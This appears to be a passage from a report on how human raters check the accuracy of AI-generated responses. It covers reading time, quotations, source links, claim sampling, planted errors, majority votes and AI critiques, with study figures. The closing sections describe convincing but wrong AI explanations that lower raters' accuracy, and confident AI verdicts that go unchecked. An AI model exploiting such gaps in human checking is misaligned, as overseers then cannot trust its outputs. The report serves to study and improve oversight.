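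A company can reduce the reading needed for each pair by having each rater judge several pairs about the same document. If a rater reads a 1,000-word report once and judges four pairs, the report adds only 250 words of reading per pair, as long as the rater can remember it or find things in it quickly.

### Would shorter responses help?

Shorter responses reduce *W*. Cutting 100 words saves an average reader about 25 seconds, and raters who tend to stop early would leave less unread. But a response can become harder to check as it gets shorter.

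In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), 31 trained crowd workers decided whether cited sources supported each sentence of a response. The workers saw the sources beside the response, with the cited passages highlighted. Some responses consisted mostly of direct quotations. Others paraphrased the same quotations, condensed them, or condensed them and added information.

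Workers took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for one system that wrote its answer before finding citations. Checking slowed down even for sentences that the sources fully supported, so errors weren't the only cause of the extra time. The condensed responses had far fewer words than the quoted ones but took workers at least as long to check. A condensed sentence may combine several passages, and the rater has to work out whether the combination is fair.

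A model could instead quote its source for important figures and statements, which would reduce *t*. The workers found quoted responses less useful than condensed ones, so a company probably wouldn't want responses made up entirely of quotations. Even an accurate quotation can mislead. In an example from the workers' instructions, a response explains how producers isolate lithium metal and then quotes a source: "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production." In the source, "these uses" refers to batteries, glass, ceramics and other products.

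### Does it help to show the source beside the claim?

Linking each claim to the right part of the source should also reduce *t*, since the rater no longer has to search for it. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, with 60 people who compared summaries of basketball games with tables of statistics. About half the summaries contained a planted error, a number that was off by at most two. In some summaries, people could point at a number to highlight the table entry it came from.

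With these links, people took 1.98 minutes per summary instead of 2.50, but they were no more likely to find the errors. They also rated their confidence slightly higher, at 4.63 out of 5 instead of 4.44. If the links make raters more confident without making them more accurate, that confidence isn't evidence of better checking. The links are still useful, because raters could use the half-minute they save to check something else.

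The benefit depends on links that support the text. Worledge and colleagues found that the citations Google Gemini gave in August and September 2024 fully supported only 15% of its sentences. Newer systems may do better, but a rater still has to read the cited passage, not just notice that there is one.

Links might also prevent false alarms like those of the hotel annotators, who seem to have marked correct statements as errors when they couldn't find them in the description.

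### Checking claims one by one

Splitting a response into separate claims makes it harder for raters to skip the end. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians read statements from summaries of hospital stays one at a time and marked each as supported, not supported, or not addressed by the patient's records. They could search the records but couldn't see the summary that the statements came from.

This brings P(read) close to 1 and probably increases P(noticed | read), because the rater has to judge every statement. But a rater who never sees the whole summary can easily miss a contradiction between two statements, and can't tell whether the summary is misleading overall or leaves out something important.

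Automatic claim lists can also waste raters' time. *VERISCORE* (2024) reports that SAFE, a system that splits text into claims, often produces trivial claims that don't need checking and claims too vague to check.

Claim-by-claim rating takes so long that raters often can't finish. At 2.4 minutes each, 20 claims take 48 minutes. A company could have raters check a random sample instead. If *e* of a response's *N* claims are wrong and the rater checks *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong claim is

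1 − C(*N* − *e*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two wrong claims out of 20 and five checks, the chance is 45%. Even perfect checking would therefore miss both errors more than half the time. Over many responses, however, random samples can give a good estimate of how often a model makes errors.

When judging a single response, raters may do better to check the claims where an error would do the most harm. Experts who reviewed 60 marked passages for Schmidtová and colleagues thought only two would probably lead customers to ask for compensation or seriously damage the company's reputation. The drawback is that raters may never check claims that look unimportant but turn out to matter.

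### Making raters read to the end

de Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the latter part of each response, to encourage raters to finish it. They didn't test this. It would probably increase P(read), but answering the questions would use some of the time allowed, and raters might search for the answers without reading the sentences around them. And, as with any comprehension question, a correct answer wouldn't show that they had noticed an error.

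Planting errors is a more direct way to test whether raters notice problems. A company could add the kinds of errors it cares about to some responses, count how many each rater reports and how many false alarms each raises, and give feedback or more time to raters who miss too many.

A few planted errors can expose an inattentive rater, but they are too few to measure a rater's detection rate precisely. If a rater finds five out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 24% to 76%. With 50 out of 100, it narrows to about 40% to 60%. Planting that many errors takes work and may make raters more alert than usual. The errors also have to be realistic, because a rater who notices an obvious error, such as the Hudson River being in Dubai, may still miss a wrong date.

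### Would several raters catch more?

If each rater independently has a chance *p* of catching an error, the chance that at least one of *k* raters catches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For three raters who each catch 30% of errors, this comes to 66%. But many companies use the majority verdict, which discards a correct catch when most of the raters miss the error. The chance that at least two of the three catch it is 22%, lower than the 30% for one rater alone.

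A company that wants to find subtle errors should therefore recheck any claim that even one rater marks, although this will produce more false alarms. If three raters each wrongly mark 10% of correct claims, and do so independently, about 27% of correct claims will get at least one mark.

Majority votes help when most raters are right. In Jain and colleagues' first round, taking the most common judgment from about five or six raters increased accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters had each had a 75% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of one another, their majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that raters tended to get the same sentences wrong, which would happen if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

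Adding raters also doesn't help if each one has too little time to check a claim. Three raters with three minutes each cost about as much as one rater with nine, but none of the three can both read 800 words and do a 2.5-minute search. The single rater, reading at 238 wpm, can finish the text and do two searches. A company may catch more false facts and unsupported claims with one rater who has enough time than with several who are rushed.

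### Can AI critiques do the checking?

An AI system can point out suspicious claims, which should increase P(noticed | read). It can also explain what is wrong with them, which should reduce *t*. In Si and colleagues' experiment, some people saw a short explanation from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 of why a claim was true or false. They took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 for people who had the Wikipedia passages, and were about as accurate overall.

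| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| The claim and Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| The claim and an AI explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People who saw a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. The model's verdicts were right 78% of the time, slightly more often than those of the people it helped.

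We can use the table to estimate how accurate an AI system has to be before its explanations help more than passages. If the system is right a fraction *a* of the time, people with explanations score 0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*), and people with passages score 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*). These scores are equal when *a* is about 70%. Current models should be well above that on most such claims. But this assumes that people would trust a better model no more than they trusted GPT-3.5, and they would probably trust it more.

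Si and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both answers, or the explanation together with the passages. Each method made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but neither made them more accurate than they were with the passages alone.

Jain and colleagues tested a more accurate assistant, which searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were correct for 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. They concentrated on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, and on those it was right only 60.5% of the time. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output.

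Only one version reliably improved accuracy, the one that showed raters the search results and selected quotations without the assistant's reasoning or verdict. Those raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. They did better on sentences that the assistant had judged correctly and no worse on the others. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters when it was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, despite repeated warnings in the instructions that it could mislead them. Showing raters two opposing arguments avoided this problem but didn't help, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

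Once raters had more experience, quotations no longer made a reliable difference on the difficult sentences. In this later round, unaided raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Showing raters the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Raters with and without help averaged about 4.6 minutes per sentence, nearly twice as long as in the first round, so some of the improvement may have come from taking more time rather than from practice.

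Jain and colleagues got their best results by accepting the assistant's verdict when it was confident and using human majority votes for the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. Accuracy was 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the quotations, both higher than the assistant's accuracy alone.

Dividing the work this way greatly reduces *n*. In a response with 20 sentences, a person would have to check about three. That would take around 12 minutes at 4.2 minutes per sentence, compared with 48 minutes to check all 20 at 2.4 minutes each. The drawback is that nobody checks the sentences where the assistant is confident but wrong. We calculate from the published accuracies that it misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that raters never saw, or nearly 8%.

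AI critiques can also make raters agree more without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people used the same AI critique to rate a research paper and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show a general effect, and we don't know which ratings were better. But if a critique directs every rater to the same problems, they will probably miss the same errors, and adding raters will help less than the formula for independent raters predicts.

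Critiques may do less harm if raters read the response and record a judgment before seeing the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance on AI advice. With this order, raters would need time to read both the response and the critique. At 238 wpm, a 200-word critique adds about 50 seconds, which an average reader doesn't have in a three-minute task with 800 words.
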